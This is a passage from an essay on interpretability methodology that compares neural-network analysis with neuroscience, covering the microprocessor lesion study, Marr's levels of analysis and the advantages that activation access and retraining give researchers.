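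Recordings of brain activity, like probes, can show that information is present without showing that it is used. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it. The other parts contain the information but apparently don't contribute it to the decision.

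Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested such methods on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. A transistor is a simple switch that does the same job in every program, and one game may need it only because that game uses a particular instruction. In a brain, the same result might be misread as evidence of cells specialized for Donkey Kong. Other transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the picture, although producing the picture wasn't their function.

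Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods had found real structure in the chip but had not explained how it processes information. Their study is a strong warning for interpretability because the methods fell short even with access close to what researchers have to neural networks. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor, remove any of them and repeat each run.

I don't think the result shows that no method could have worked. The lesion experiments searched for parts that mattered, without a hypothesis about what those parts did. Suppose a researcher proposed that a group of transistors adds binary numbers and that one wire holds the carry. She could set the wire to 1, predict the new sum and check it. This is essentially an interchange intervention, and a correct hypothesis about the chip would pass it.

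### How much of neuroscience to borrow

Hu and colleagues think that interpretability is repeating the history of neuroscience, which moved from labelling single cells to asking how groups of cells represent information and pass it on. They draw five principles from that history:

- Treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, because a method that finds structure at one level doesn't show that the explanation lies there.
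- Separate the information that a component contains from the information that later components use.
- Separate the fact that a component matters from what it does.
- Once several components have roles, find out how the roles depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and use the answer to reconsider the original choice of level.

They add that all these inferences depend on how researchers took the measurements. A finding from the prefrontal cortex illustrates the first principle. Researchers could still read task information from a population of cells after excluding all the cells that individually responded to it. An explanation based on those responsive cells would have missed much of what the population encoded.

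Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, similarly criticize the many studies that locate a component that affects the output and treat this as an explanation. For example, researchers located factual knowledge in certain layers of a GPT model, but that didn't tell them which layers to edit to change a fact. Neuroscientists likewise knew for a long time where the brain processes speech, but they understood what the individual areas did only after somebody proposed the steps that speech processing requires.

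Vilas and colleagues also doubt that a complete map of the parts will by itself lead to an explanation. Large projects to map the brain's connections disappointed many of their supporters. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but have not been able to derive its behaviour from the map.

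Both papers recommend the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. At the computational level, a cash register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it adds decimal digits from right to left and carries. At the implementation level, it is a set of gears or chips. He et al. think that interpretability has concentrated on implementation and given too little attention to what a model's behaviour is for. The levels also constrain one another. For example, a transformer's limited depth is enough to rule out some algorithms without looking at its activations.

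These lessons concern how to reason from evidence, and I see no reason why they should apply less to networks than to brains. The practical standards are another matter, because many of them reflect what biologists can't do. A biologist records a small share of an animal's cells, averages over noisy repetitions, and can't raise the same animal twice. With a network, researchers have three advantages:

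- **Direct access.** They can record and change every activation, so they can test a predicted change at the exact place where a hypothesis says it should occur.
- **Exact repetition.** They can run the same input twice with one activation changed and everything before it identical. In a brain, some of the difference between two trials is always noise.
- **Retraining.** They can train the network again from different random starting weights and see which parts of an explanation survive.

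Evidence that is good enough to support a claim about a brain is not always good enough to support one about a network. A neuroscientist who has no way to change a cell's activity might reasonably publish a correlation between that activity and a stimulus. An interpretability researcher who reports only a correlation has usually left out a quick experiment, in which she changes the activity inside the network and measures the effect.

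Retraining has already produced results that would be very hard to get in biology. The networks that tracked rearranged objects learned different algorithms when only the order of their training data changed. Hu and colleagues report other cases in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. A researcher who has studied only one trained network can't tell which of these cases applies.

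Retraining also bears on Buller's demand that each type of computational state correspond to a type of physical state. The demand is reasonable for an explanation of a single network, where researchers can test it directly, for instance by checking whether the same direction in activation space holds the carry for every sum. Between two networks, the correspondence usually fails at the level of individual neurons, since each training run may put the carry somewhere else. To support a claim about how networks of some kind add in general, researchers therefore need a separate translation from physical to computational states for each network, and they need to show that the translations aren't performing the addition themselves.

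Outsiders have few of these advantages with commercial models. A company may provide only the text a model produces, and retraining a large model costs too much for almost anyone. When Da Pelo and colleagues sent the same question to hosted models 150 times, with settings that should remove all randomness, the answers still varied. The researchers also couldn't get the models' token probabilities consistently, so they estimated them by counting answers. Researchers in this position must study a system from its behaviour, much as psychologists do, and Buller's doubts apply fully to them.
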